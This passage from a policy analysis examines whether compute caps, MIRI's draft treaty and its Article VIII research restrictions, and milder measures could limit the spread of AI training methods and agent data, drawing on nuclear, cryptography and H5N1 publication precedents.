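The estimate that skill in pretraining takes a year or more to acquire relies on Marin, whose team needed more than a year to get from its first large model to its 535-billion-parameter one. Marin had donated computing and experienced people, so a group without them would probably need longer. A team gathers data and learns to run its cluster in the same months, so the delays overlap and adding up a column would overstate the total.

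Each of these delays is long mainly for the first team. General agent data took about a year to work out, but a second team can now download it in an afternoon. Pretraining skill is the main exception, because each new team still has to acquire at least some of it by training models.

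## Would limits on training compute be enough without limits on publication?

Training an agent with a published method takes chips, which can't be downloaded. This suggests that governments could let people publish what they like and limit how much computing anyone may use for training.

Computing is a large part of what a leading model costs, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that developers have reliably got better models by spending more on it. Chips are also much easier to monitor than ideas, because a government can inspect the few companies that supply them and those companies' customers, but not everyone who has read a paper. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

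The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has turned this into detailed rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the United States and China to lead. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 gives its main limits:

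| Threshold | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| A cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep the chips in a monitored facility |
| Training above 10^22 FLOP | The developer must report the run, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

An H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations per second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one a well-funded university laboratory owns. At full capacity, it would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so its owner couldn't secretly pretrain a large model soon enough to be useful.

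The pretraining limits would have prohibited all five of the from-scratch models discussed earlier, which Aguirre's much higher cap would have allowed. The post-training limit targets models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the published weights, but think governments could stop large modifications.

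MIRI doesn't think chip limits are enough, and its draft also restricts research. Two calculations, one about fine-tuning and one about efficiency, show why.

### Fine-tuning an agent falls below the limits

Raoof and colleagues needed 160 GPU-hours for each of their 10,000-trajectory experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, using GH200s, Nvidia chips that are about as fast as H100s. At 10^15 operations per second, the most computing such a run can have used is

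$$160 \times 3600 \times 10^{15} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is about a seventeenth of the amount that triggers monitoring. The true figure is probably much lower, because chips spend a lot of their time waiting for data. Their datasets of this size held up to about 145 million tokens, and the model read them seven times. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to only 5 × 10^19.

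The final 32-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 trajectories. The reported five hours on 96 chips gives a maximum of 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, but the reported hours are doubtful, so it is worth checking this against the amount of text. The long trajectories that Raoof and colleagues preferred averaged about 14,700 tokens each, so 100,000 of them hold roughly 1.47 billion tokens. The model read them five times:

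$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.47 \times 10^{9}) \times 5 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

To do this in the reported time, the chips would have had to run at about 80% of full speed, twice the rate Ai2 achieved with Olmo 3. The run probably took longer than reported, but that doesn't change the number of operations, which is about a seventh of the monitoring threshold and a seventieth of the limit above which post-training is banned.

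RL needs more computing. The table gives the FLOP each run would have used if its chips had worked at full speed throughout:

| Post-training run | Chip-hours | FLOP at full speed | Under MIRI's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, fine-tuned on 10,000 trajectories | 160 | 5.8 × 10^20 | No oversight |
| 8B model, RL by Raoof and colleagues | 1,100 (older A100 chips) | 1.2 × 10^21 | No oversight |
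| 32B model, fine-tuned on 100,000 trajectories | 480, probably too low | 1.7 × 10^21 | No oversight |
| DeepSWE, 32B model, RL | 9,200 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Monitored |
| DeepSeek-R1, all post-training | 147,000 | 5.3 × 10^23 | Banned |

DeepSeek's true figure would fall below the ban's threshold if its chips averaged less than about a fifth of full speed, which is possible. Still, the limits would clearly restrict large RL runs more than imitation. Outsiders would then have a stronger reason to use published trajectories, because someone else has already used the compute needed to discover the behaviour in them.

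These calculations omit the compute used to run the teacher and train the base model. The teacher's share is small because writing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. A teacher with as many active parameters as the student would use about 10^20 FLOP to write 100,000 trajectories once, and discarded attempts would add to that. MIRI's thresholds apply to training, so they wouldn't count the teacher's compute.

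Pretraining the base model, Qwen3-32B, used by far the most compute. If Ai2's estimate of how much text it was trained on is right, pretraining took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 4,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. MIRI's draft would have banned that pretraining run. But the model's weights are already public, and the draft counts fine-tuning as a separate run, whereas Aguirre would count the two together.

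The limit on cluster size is more of an obstacle than the limits on FLOP. Raoof and colleagues used 96 chips for their fine-tuning, six times what the draft allows outside a monitored facility. At Ai2's efficiency, the 32-billion-parameter run could be done on 16 H100s in two or three days. Raoof and colleagues' RL run used only 24 A100s, equivalent to fewer than eight H100s, and it raised the small model's score on a sample of SWE-bench Verified from 23.7% to 35.7%.

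Larger models are harder to fit on unmonitored chips. R1 only just fits on 16 H100s to answer questions, and ordinary training needs several times as much memory. Fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Ultra on the same 100,000 trajectories would take only about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, but it would probably need a cluster that would be monitored under the draft. Inspectors might then see the run, but it wouldn't need approval because it is below 10^22 FLOP. Techniques that adjust only a small part of the weights need less memory, so they might allow some of this work to run on unmonitored chips.

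Governments could lower the monitoring threshold to cover agent fine-tuning. To cover the 8-billion-parameter runs, the threshold would have to be about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in 14 hours. MIRI estimates that an H100 is 3 to 10 times as fast as most consumer PC hardware, so a home computer could pass the threshold in two to six days. A rule that strict would cover hobbyists and students, and enforcing it would mean monitoring ordinary computers.

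### A fixed limit allows more capable models every year

If better methods raise algorithmic efficiency by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years a fixed compute limit $C$ will allow what a limit of $C \times g^t$ allows today.

Scher and colleagues use a factor of three a year, taken from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. That paper found that the computing needed to reach a given score at predicting text halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, or an annual factor of 1.8 to 5.3. A factor of six is slightly above that range, so it is better treated as a pessimistic case than as a measurement. Marin's efficiency gain of 3.6 times in practice over roughly a year does make it more plausible.

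| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^24 limit allows after two years, in today's FLOP | Years until 10^22 FLOP achieves what 10^24 does today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.2 × 10^24 | 7.8 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 |

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a builder who obeyed the 10^24 limit in late 2028 could train a model that would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP now, more than Nvidia used to pretrain Nemotron 3 Ultra. If it improves sixfold, the model would take well over 10^25 FLOP now, and only about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025. The last column matters more for enforcement, because once 10^22 FLOP is enough for a model that needs 10^24 today, a university laboratory could train it in a few weeks without telling anyone.

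The draft lets its technical body change the thresholds, and in an emergency the body's director could change them immediately for 30 days. To keep pace with a threefold yearly gain, the threshold above which training is banned would have to fall from 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 1.2 × 10^22 after four, almost down to the present monitoring threshold. Scher and colleagues conclude that without restrictions on research, verification would last only a few years unless it were draconian, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous.

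These projections are uncertain. The rate describes text prediction and may not hold for agent work, which depends heavily on post-training. Ho and colleagues studied years in which the leading developers could buy as many chips as they could afford, and a cap would change that. Progress is also uneven. They estimated that the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut computing needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at the average rate. If a regulator lowered the threshold on a fixed schedule, another invention like that could leave it too high.

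Efficiency gains also help only the people who know the methods, and publication makes the methods available to everyone. If every developer kept its improvements secret, an outsider in 2028 would get about as much from 10^24 FLOP as an outsider does today.

### Do better methods need large experiments?

Chip limits could also slow the search for better methods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that more computing lets researchers run more experiments to check their ideas. If the gains come mostly from large experiments, a cap on training compute would slow them, and the projections above would be too high.

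Barnett (2025) tested this for MIRI in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The Transformer paper's experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly as much as one of Raoof and colleagues' small fine-tuning runs. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible amount. Most of those nine do the same calculation more efficiently, so their inventors could show that the result was unchanged without training a whole model.

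Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. About half the improvements he studied would still have been possible if no researcher could use more computing than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half would also have been possible with a limit of eight H100s. He draws the same conclusion about American export controls, since rival countries probably already have enough chips for this kind of research.

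MIRI's thresholds are looser than those. In Barnett's list, 24 of the 36 improvements took less than 10^22 FLOP in total, and the most any of them took was 3.9 × 10^23. The thresholds would have stopped even less than these totals suggest, because each total covers all the runs in a paper and the draft's limits mostly apply to single runs. Barnett could estimate the hardware for 23 of the papers, and 15 of those used the equivalent of 16 H100s or fewer. The other eight were about spreading large models across many chips or fitting them into memory, which is hard to test without many chips.

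The reply looks stronger for recent work. Excluding experiments that used negligible compute, the compute used per improvement grew by about 2.5 times a year. Seven of the eight improvements from 2024 took more than 10^22 FLOP. If the trends continue, a typical improvement will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and Barnett accepts that caps at that level may slow progress.

His totals also leave out failed experiments and later checks that a method still helps at full size. The failures Hugging Face describes suggest that both can take a lot of compute. If the true compute were ten times the published figure, seven of the 36 improvements would have needed more than 10^24 FLOP in total. He could not count the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which run the largest experiments.

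However, growing use of compute doesn't prove growing need. Researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use less compute, and Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that need less compute. Published work already helps them do this. Marin's formulas predict the results of runs 300 times larger, so a researcher could plan a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit from experiments of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which need no approval.

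Barnett studied only pretraining, but the evidence on agent data supports the same conclusion. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks in separate runs, each far below the monitoring threshold. The whole comparison took at most 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and probably less than a tenth of that. The draft counts a large-scale search over training settings as a training run, so an inspector might argue that the comparison was one run. But the inspector could not distinguish it from 95 unrelated student projects by the computing alone.

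A cap on training compute would probably slow the discovery of methods that only show their value at large scale, but it would have much less effect on discoveries that need little compute and none on methods already published. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 improvements that Barnett traced in DeepSeek-V3, and it could read about the other 12 for free.

### Waiting to act

Some governments may prefer to limit chips first and consider publication later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) identifies three likely ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they wanted to: the spread of hardware, continued progress in algorithms, and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. He argues that because researchers understand AI development poorly, nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return arrives. He therefore recommends acting early, with measures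 that sacrifice relatively little today.

Limits on chips directly restrict the spread of hardware. They would also prevent new open-weight models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, which helps at least while serious damage requires a model of that size. They affect algorithms only by making some research harder. A government can still register a chip several years after its sale, as MIRI's draft would require for large clusters, but it can't recall a paper that thousands of people have downloaded.

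## What would a restriction on methods and data forbid?

MIRI's draft combines its chip limits with a restriction on research, and Article VIII specifies which research it would restrict. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

MIRI has published two versions of the article. One is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The other is in the paper by Scher and colleagues. They differ enough to change which publications would be legal:

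| Website version | Paper version |
|---|---|
| Improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would improve capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing needed |
| Distributed training, and training methods optimised for consumer or other widely available hardware | Distributed training that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods specifically optimised to evade the compute thresholds |
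| Research into kinds of AI other than machine learning | No separate category, but the article applies to other kinds of AI |
| Advances in making AI chips | The same |
| Design of faster or more efficient AI chips | The same |

The website version has no minimum size, so it would cover an improvement that saves 1% of the computing. The paper version uses the words "significantly" and "dramatically" without figures, and it might allow much of what Scher and colleagues want to stop. Suppose researchers publish twelve improvements in a year, each making training 10% more efficient. None is dramatic, but together they make training about three times as efficient ($1.1^{12} \approx 3.1$), which is the yearly gain that Scher and colleagues give as a reason for restricting research.

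The two versions also treat fine-tuning on limited hardware differently. The website version would probably cover improvements to techniques that adjust only a small part of a model's weights, because these suit widely available hardware. The paper version would cover such a technique only if someone had designed it specifically to evade the thresholds, and most people who work on these techniques just want to save memory.

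### Controlled and banned research

An international Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned (called "prohibited" in the paper version). Controlled research could remain legal, but governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. They would have to prevent banned research. Neither version gives a criterion for deciding which class research belongs in.

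The clause on sharing applies only to banned research. It forbids governments to assist, encourage or share such research, "including by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing" or supplying controlled tools or chips. Another clause requires each government to prevent banned research by anyone in its jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues want every state to be responsible for stopping its part of a project split between countries, such as when a company in one country employs someone in another to operate chips in a third.

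On that reading, a government would have to stop a university from teaching a banned method and a website from hosting a paper about it. But no clause forbids publishing controlled research, so the effect on publication depends mostly on how the division sorts the research, and nobody can know that in advance.

The division could also move the boundaries. In an emergency the director could move them immediately for 30 days, as with the compute thresholds. A researcher might start a project legally and find that publishing it had become illegal by the time the paper was ready, though both versions let researchers ask the division for a ruling.

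Each country would need an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and take reports from people who discover a restricted method by accident. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft, Scher (2025) called verifying the research ban one of its weak points. He was somewhat reassured that the top AI companies employ only 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff, though the later paper raises the estimate to about 5,000. These staff are the people most likely to discover new frontier methods, but far more people could share or use one. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and note that Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025. Scher also warned that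 verification would get much harder once AI systems did most of the research, because inspectors would have to check what the models were working on.

### Other proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance that reduces the computing, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or that raises its capabilities. This definition is close to the first category in Article VIII, but the draft treaty doesn't restrict such advances. Instead, governments would review the cap at least once a year and lower it as methods improved. The draft would also ban the transfer and possession of systems above the cap, so nobody could legally share their weights, but it has no rule against publishing methods or data. Developers would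 also have to report what they learned about dangerous capabilities.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, objects to publication but hasn't proposed a specific rule against it. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour criticise American companies for publishing key techniques and important benchmarks and data. They point out that no one would let Lockheed Martin publish critical details of the F-35 fighter. They want an international agreement that prohibits superintelligence and regulates and monitors its "precursors", a term that includes techniques as well as equipment. They don't say how regulating a technique would affect the publication of papers about it.

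Of the tool-AI proposals, Aguirre's comes closest to restricting methods and data, but his limits on public release don't clearly cover papers or datasets. So MIRI's draft is the only one of these plans that explicitly bans publishing some research.

MIRI's draft is meant to prevent superintelligence. It would leave existing models in use, including those that already work as agents, but stop most work on improving general models, including those that only answer questions. A tool-only regime would do nearly the opposite, allowing better tools but forbidding general agents, even fairly weak ones.

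The website version's definition of training methods excludes anything that doesn't change a model's weights, such as prompting. A harness changes no weights, so publishing one that lets a question-answering model run commands would apparently be legal. The paper's commentary is less clear, because Scher and colleagues say they want to stop advances in the algorithms for running models as well as for training them. Even so, a government that copied Article VIII into a tool-only law would probably have to add harnesses to it.

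### Five publications under Article VIII

Here is how the two versions would probably treat five kinds of publication, assuming each contained new work:

| Publication | Website version | Paper version |
|---|---|---|
| The DeepSeek-R1 report | Restricted | Probably restricted |
| A dataset of agent trajectories | Method restricted, files unclear | Probably unrestricted |
| A public training environment | Unclear | Probably unrestricted |
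| A pretraining corpus | Filtering method restricted, text unclear | Unrestricted unless the filtering brings a large gain |
| An interpretability paper | Unrestricted, with exceptions | Unrestricted, with fewer exceptions |

The R1 report is the clearest example of what would be forbidden. The website version's definition of methods includes post-training and gives RL algorithms as an example. Under the paper version, a lawyer could argue that a better score in a school mathematics contest is not progress toward superintelligence, but R1 was a general-purpose model and the gain from RL was large. DeepSeek could still have published R1's test scores and safety assessment without the method, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

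The R1 report has been public since January 2025, though, and Article VIII covers *improvements*. Once most developers have used a method for nearly two years, describing it again doesn't improve anything. The paper version also provides for a list of approved techniques for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and a method as common as GRPO would probably be on it. People who repeat a published recipe, as Siri did on a tiny model, arguably aren't doing restricted research. This seriously limits what the article could do about agents, because outsiders have built most of their agents by repeating or adapting known recipes.

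It is harder to tell whether the restriction covers trajectory datasets, because neither version names data in its list of restricted research. The website version covers data through its definition, which counts "data curation" and "data generation" as methods. The paper version has the same definition, but the first category on its list no longer refers to that definition.

The website version would restrict Raoof and colleagues' account of how they chose tasks, teachers and trajectories for OpenThoughts-Agent, because it shows how to make better training data. One could argue that the restriction must also cover the 100,000 trajectories this method produced, since anyone who trains on them gets the benefit without having to understand the method. On the other hand, the article restricts research, and a recording of an agent at work isn't research. A company that logs what its coding agent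 does all day produces much the same kind of file, and it would be hard to explain why the trajectories were restricted but ordinary logs were not. A regulator might try to treat the dataset as a "controlled tool", but neither version defines that term.

The paper version would probably not forbid the dataset. The agent trained on it was far weaker than the leading closed models, so it is hard to call the data a step toward superintelligence. But for a tool-only regime, the dataset may be the most important of the five publications, because training on it taught an already knowledgeable model to carry out long tasks by itself.

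A public environment consists of software, a task and tests, none of which is a training method. The website version would restrict the scaling law that He, Chen and colleagues fitted, because the law shows how to use a training budget more efficiently, but it might not restrict the environments they trained on. A publisher could also call an environment a benchmark, and Article VIII doesn't mention benchmarks.

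The paper version adds another difficulty by permitting and encouraging research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. Environments in which an agent updates patient records, files invoices or books flights each look like specific applications, but agents improve most when they train in many different environments. If a thousand such environments each qualified for the exemption, a regulator who judged them one at a time would approve them all, even though together they could make a very good training set for a general agent.

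It is hard to decide when the text in a pretraining corpus becomes the product of restricted research. The raw Common Crawl archive clearly isn't such a product. Under the website version, the filters and mixture formula that Ai2 applied to the archive are data curation, so publishing better ones would be restricted. The text is still just web pages, but someone who downloads the finished corpus gets most of the benefit of the filters, and could work out roughly what they do by comparing the corpus with the raw archive.

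The compute limits would do more than Article VIII to control how people use a corpus. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a run of 10^22 FLOP can train a one-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Training a larger model on that much text would require inspectors' approval. Fine-tuning on trajectories takes much less computing, so it would mostly not need approval.

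Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal calculations lead to its answers. MIRI seems to want this work to continue, because the website version invites countries to contribute voluntarily to safety research and names interpretability as an example. A study that only explains how a model adds numbers doesn't improve any method. But suppose the researchers also find that several of the model's layers contribute almost nothing, and that deleting them makes the model faster without changing its answers. Deleting them changes the weights and makes the model more efficient to use, so the website version might restrict that one finding and leave the rest of the study alone. The paper version would restrict it only if the saving in training was dramatic. Researchers often can't tell beforehand whether a study will produce a finding like this.

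### Slowing research as the aim

Restrictions on sharing methods would slow AI research generally, and some supporters consider this most of the benefit. AI has advanced largely because researchers shared their ideas. Google's researchers published the Transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their models on it. If laboratories stopped sharing methods, each would have to rediscover what the others knew, which would leave more time to learn how to make AI safe.

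Some people who also want AI to slow down would rather make all research public. If every discovery became public immediately, companies couldn't profit from keeping one secret, so they would have less reason to race for the next. Outsiders could also check developers' safety claims more easily than if nobody could discuss the methods. Secrecy could also fail when the stakes were highest. If the American and Chinese governments oversaw each other's laboratories and published nothing, both would learn of any extremely efficient new way to train AI, and either could use it in secret.

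Supporters of openness accept that published algorithms are hard to contain. They would encourage companies to make progress in ways that don't spread easily, such as building huge libraries of RL environments. Judging by the public hubs, this would work only if companies kept the libraries private, since an environment is about as easy to copy as any other software.

A temporary slowdown helps most if safety research gains ground on capabilities while it lasts. A ban on sharing that slowed both equally would help much less. MIRI can accept an equal slowdown more easily than most because it wants a halt that might last decades. A tool-only regime can't, because it would want research on tools to continue as fast as possible. It would therefore need a much narrower restriction than MIRI's.

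### Milder measures

A government could also try measures weaker than Article VIII. The table ranks five of them by how much each would probably add to the delays outsiders already face. The ranking applies only to new material, since none of the measures can recall what people have already downloaded. The ranking is based mostly on reasoning from earlier cases, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain.

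| Measure | Who would act | What it would stop | How it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on hosting sites | Governments, through a few large sites | Easy downloads of new datasets, environments and code | Files move to other sites or countries, and reviewers can't always recognise them |
| Structured access | Publishers of datasets and environments | Large-scale RL on hosted environments, casual copying of data | One leak releases a dataset, and outsiders can generate substitutes |
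| Delayed publication | Authors, funders and journals | Use of new methods during the delay | Someone else finds and publishes the method first |
| Voluntary withholding | Developers | The spread of their own recipes | A rival publishes something similar |
| Conference ethics review | Conference organisers | Very little directly | Authors have already posted the paper online |

Duties on hosting sites come first because they would also affect publishers who don't want to cooperate. A rule for a handful of sites such as Hugging Face would reach a large share of what outsiders download. It would hinder the sharing of environments more than trajectories, and papers hardly at all, because smaller files are easier to share by other means. At about four characters per token, the OpenThoughts-Agent trajectories come to roughly 6 GB of plain text, which fits on a memory stick, while the containers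 for the R2E-Gym environments take up 4 TB. The sites would also need to know what to remove, and would face the same questions about logs and benchmarks that make Article VIII unclear.

Structured access requires publishers to agree to it or a law to force them. It works much better for environments than for trajectories, because the publisher of an environment can cap the number of attempts. SFT needs the full text of the trajectories, so whoever trains on them must have a copy or let the publisher do the training. A publisher could give copies only to vetted researchers under a contract, but any one of them could leak the whole dataset.

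OpenAI's GPT-3 is an early example of structured access to a model. In his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane studied that arrangement and two other attempts to share AI research more cautiously, drawing on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field between 2019 and 2021. He found some minor successes but slow progress overall, with resistance from the research community. Outsiders can also weaken a restriction by cheaply generating synthetic environments as substitutes.

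Delayed publication has a more predictable effect. If training efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ a year and every developer waits $d$ years before publishing, outsiders need $g^d$ times as much computing as the leaders for the same result. With a threefold yearly gain, they need about 1.7 times as much under a six-month delay and three times as much under a one-year delay. The gap stays the same size, whereas under permanent secrecy it would keep growing. These figures are upper limits because they assume that outsiders discover nothing themselves and that nobody publishes early.

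OpenAI tried something similar with model weights in 2019, when it released its GPT-2 language model in stages, from smaller versions to larger ones. Shevlane records that an undergraduate reproduced the model, and argues that staged release depends on coordination among researchers. A delay on agent datasets would have the same problem, because several groups are working on them at once and each would like to publish first.

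Voluntary withholding may have slowed the spread of methods more than any other measure in the table so far, but asking for more of it would probably add little. The leading American developers already keep their data and methods to themselves. The groups that still publish, such as Ai2, Hugging Face and DeepSeek, have reasons to do so and are unlikely to stop if asked. Withholding work would also hurt individual researchers' careers. Shevlane notes that job advertisements often ask for first-author papers at the main AI conferences, and that some corporate laboratories consider publications when deciding on promotions.

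In 2020, the NeurIPS conference began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. Conference ethics review could go further and reject papers that spread dangerous methods, but many rejected papers would stay online, because authors often post a paper when they submit it. Shevlane reports that conferences generally tolerate this. Companies can also publish reports without a conference, like the one on DeepSeek-V4. Review can even lead authors to publish more about their methods, because referees usually ask for more detail, as they did with R1.

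## Have restrictions on publishing research worked before, and would they be lawful?

Governments have tried before to stop scientists from publishing. The best-documented cases are American and concern nuclear weapons design, cryptography (the science of secret codes) and bird flu experiments. The results differed greatly, mostly because of how many other people had the knowledge and whether using it required rare materials.

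### Nuclear weapon design

Physicists began nuclear secrecy themselves. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal paper supervised by MIRI, describes how Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld results that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. The most important was probably a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Szilard's small group may therefore have slowed the German program considerably by withholding this one measurement.

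Congress turned this practice into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered the manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production of the material inside them. A 1954 revision added their design. Such information is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government file. The 1954 revision also let companies see some of it so they could build civilian reactors. The government has since declassified a good deal of this information, much of which physicists could already have worked out.

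The government has gone to court only once to enforce this rule against a publisher. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article in March, reasoning that free speech did not cover information that might lead to nuclear annihilation. In September a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine ran the article that autumn. No higher court ruled on whether "born secret" is constitutional.

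The law is still in force after 80 years. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no other group has been widely reported to have acquired one. Mark and Scher give secrecy some credit for this but concede that its effect may be indirect. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium probably explains more, since reading Morland's article did not give anyone either material.

### Cryptography

The US government classed encryption as a munition for much of the Cold War. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. The notes to *Article VIII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mention hundreds of such orders on cryptography patents. But the Act does not cover researchers who publish without applying for a patent. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to exchange secret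 messages without first sharing a key, and within two years other researchers had published a practical system.

Export controls had more effect. Companies needed a licence to sell encryption software abroad, and in the 1990s they could usually get one only by weakening the product. Exported web browsers typically used 40-bit keys, and a computer testing a million keys a second could try all $2^{40}$ (about 1.1 trillion) of them in under 13 days. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key, the length that browsers sold inside the United States could use, would take about $10^{25}$ years.

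The controls applied to software but not to printed books. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, therefore printed its source code as a book, shipped it to Europe and scanned the pages to rebuild the program. In 1999, a survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States.

Two academics also challenged the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence as an arms exporter. A district court ruled for him in 1996, and a panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999. The full appeal court then withdrew the panel's opinion so it could rehear the case. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to share encryption code for a course on computers and the law. In 2000 a different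 appeal court held that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

By then the government had largely given up on restricting encryption. It had moved commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's controls in 1996, and in January 2000 it lifted most restrictions on retail and open-source encryption. The controls delayed the use of strong encryption in ordinary products by some years but did not stop the methods from spreading. Many websites also went on accepting the weak keys that the controls had required for exports, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

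### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Teams led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

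In December 2011 a US government advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals agreed to wait. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extended to a year.

The plan to withhold the details was hard to carry out because health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks wanted to know which mutations to look for, and nobody had a way to give the details only to them. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. In March the advisory board read revised versions of both papers and changed its mind, voting for publication unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, with the methods and mutations included,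 so the restriction only delayed the papers by four to six months.

Limits on doing the experiments lasted longer than limits on describing them. The researchers' own pause lasted a year. In 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and didn't resume it until 2017.

### How closely AI training resembles these cases

| | Nuclear design | Cryptography | H5N1 | AI training methods |
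|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the knowledge | Few, mostly working for governments | A few academics in the 1970s, thousands of people by the 1990s | Few had these results, many laboratories could repeat them | Thousands to tens of thousands |
| Scarce material | Plutonium or enriched uranium | None | Virus samples and a high-security laboratory | Many chips for pretraining, few for fine-tuning |
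| Commercial work | Very little before civilian reactors | A great deal by the 1990s | Very little | A great deal |
| Copies already abroad | The Soviet Union had the plutonium design by 1945 | Yes | Yes, one team was Dutch | Yes, many of the most detailed recipes are Chinese |
| How long the restriction held | Still in force | Until 2000 for most products | About six months | |

The figure for AI comes from *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate. Far fewer people can lead a frontier project. The notes to *Article IX*, another part of MIRI's draft treaty, quote David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI laboratory, as saying in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with the computing power to develop a frontier model.

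If so few people matter, keeping new frontier discoveries secret looks feasible, much as it was for Szilard's colleagues. But people outside the leading companies mostly build agents with methods that are already public, and restricting those methods now would be more like restricting cryptography in the 1990s.

Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science. The comparison works fairly well for pretraining a large model but badly for fine-tuning an agent, which can take less computing power than MIRI's draft would monitor. Chips also become less of a barrier as methods improve. Better bomb designs use less fissile material too, but every design needs some, and people don't have it at home as they do chips.

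Unlike AI recipes, the H5N1 papers had a dangerous part that was easy to identify, namely a few mutations and the procedure for producing them. In the R1 report, the useful part is spread over the reward rules, the order of the training stages and the settings, and removing all of that would leave little to publish. Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are hard to secure because they are often small pieces of knowledge. A researcher can remember one and take it to a new employer.

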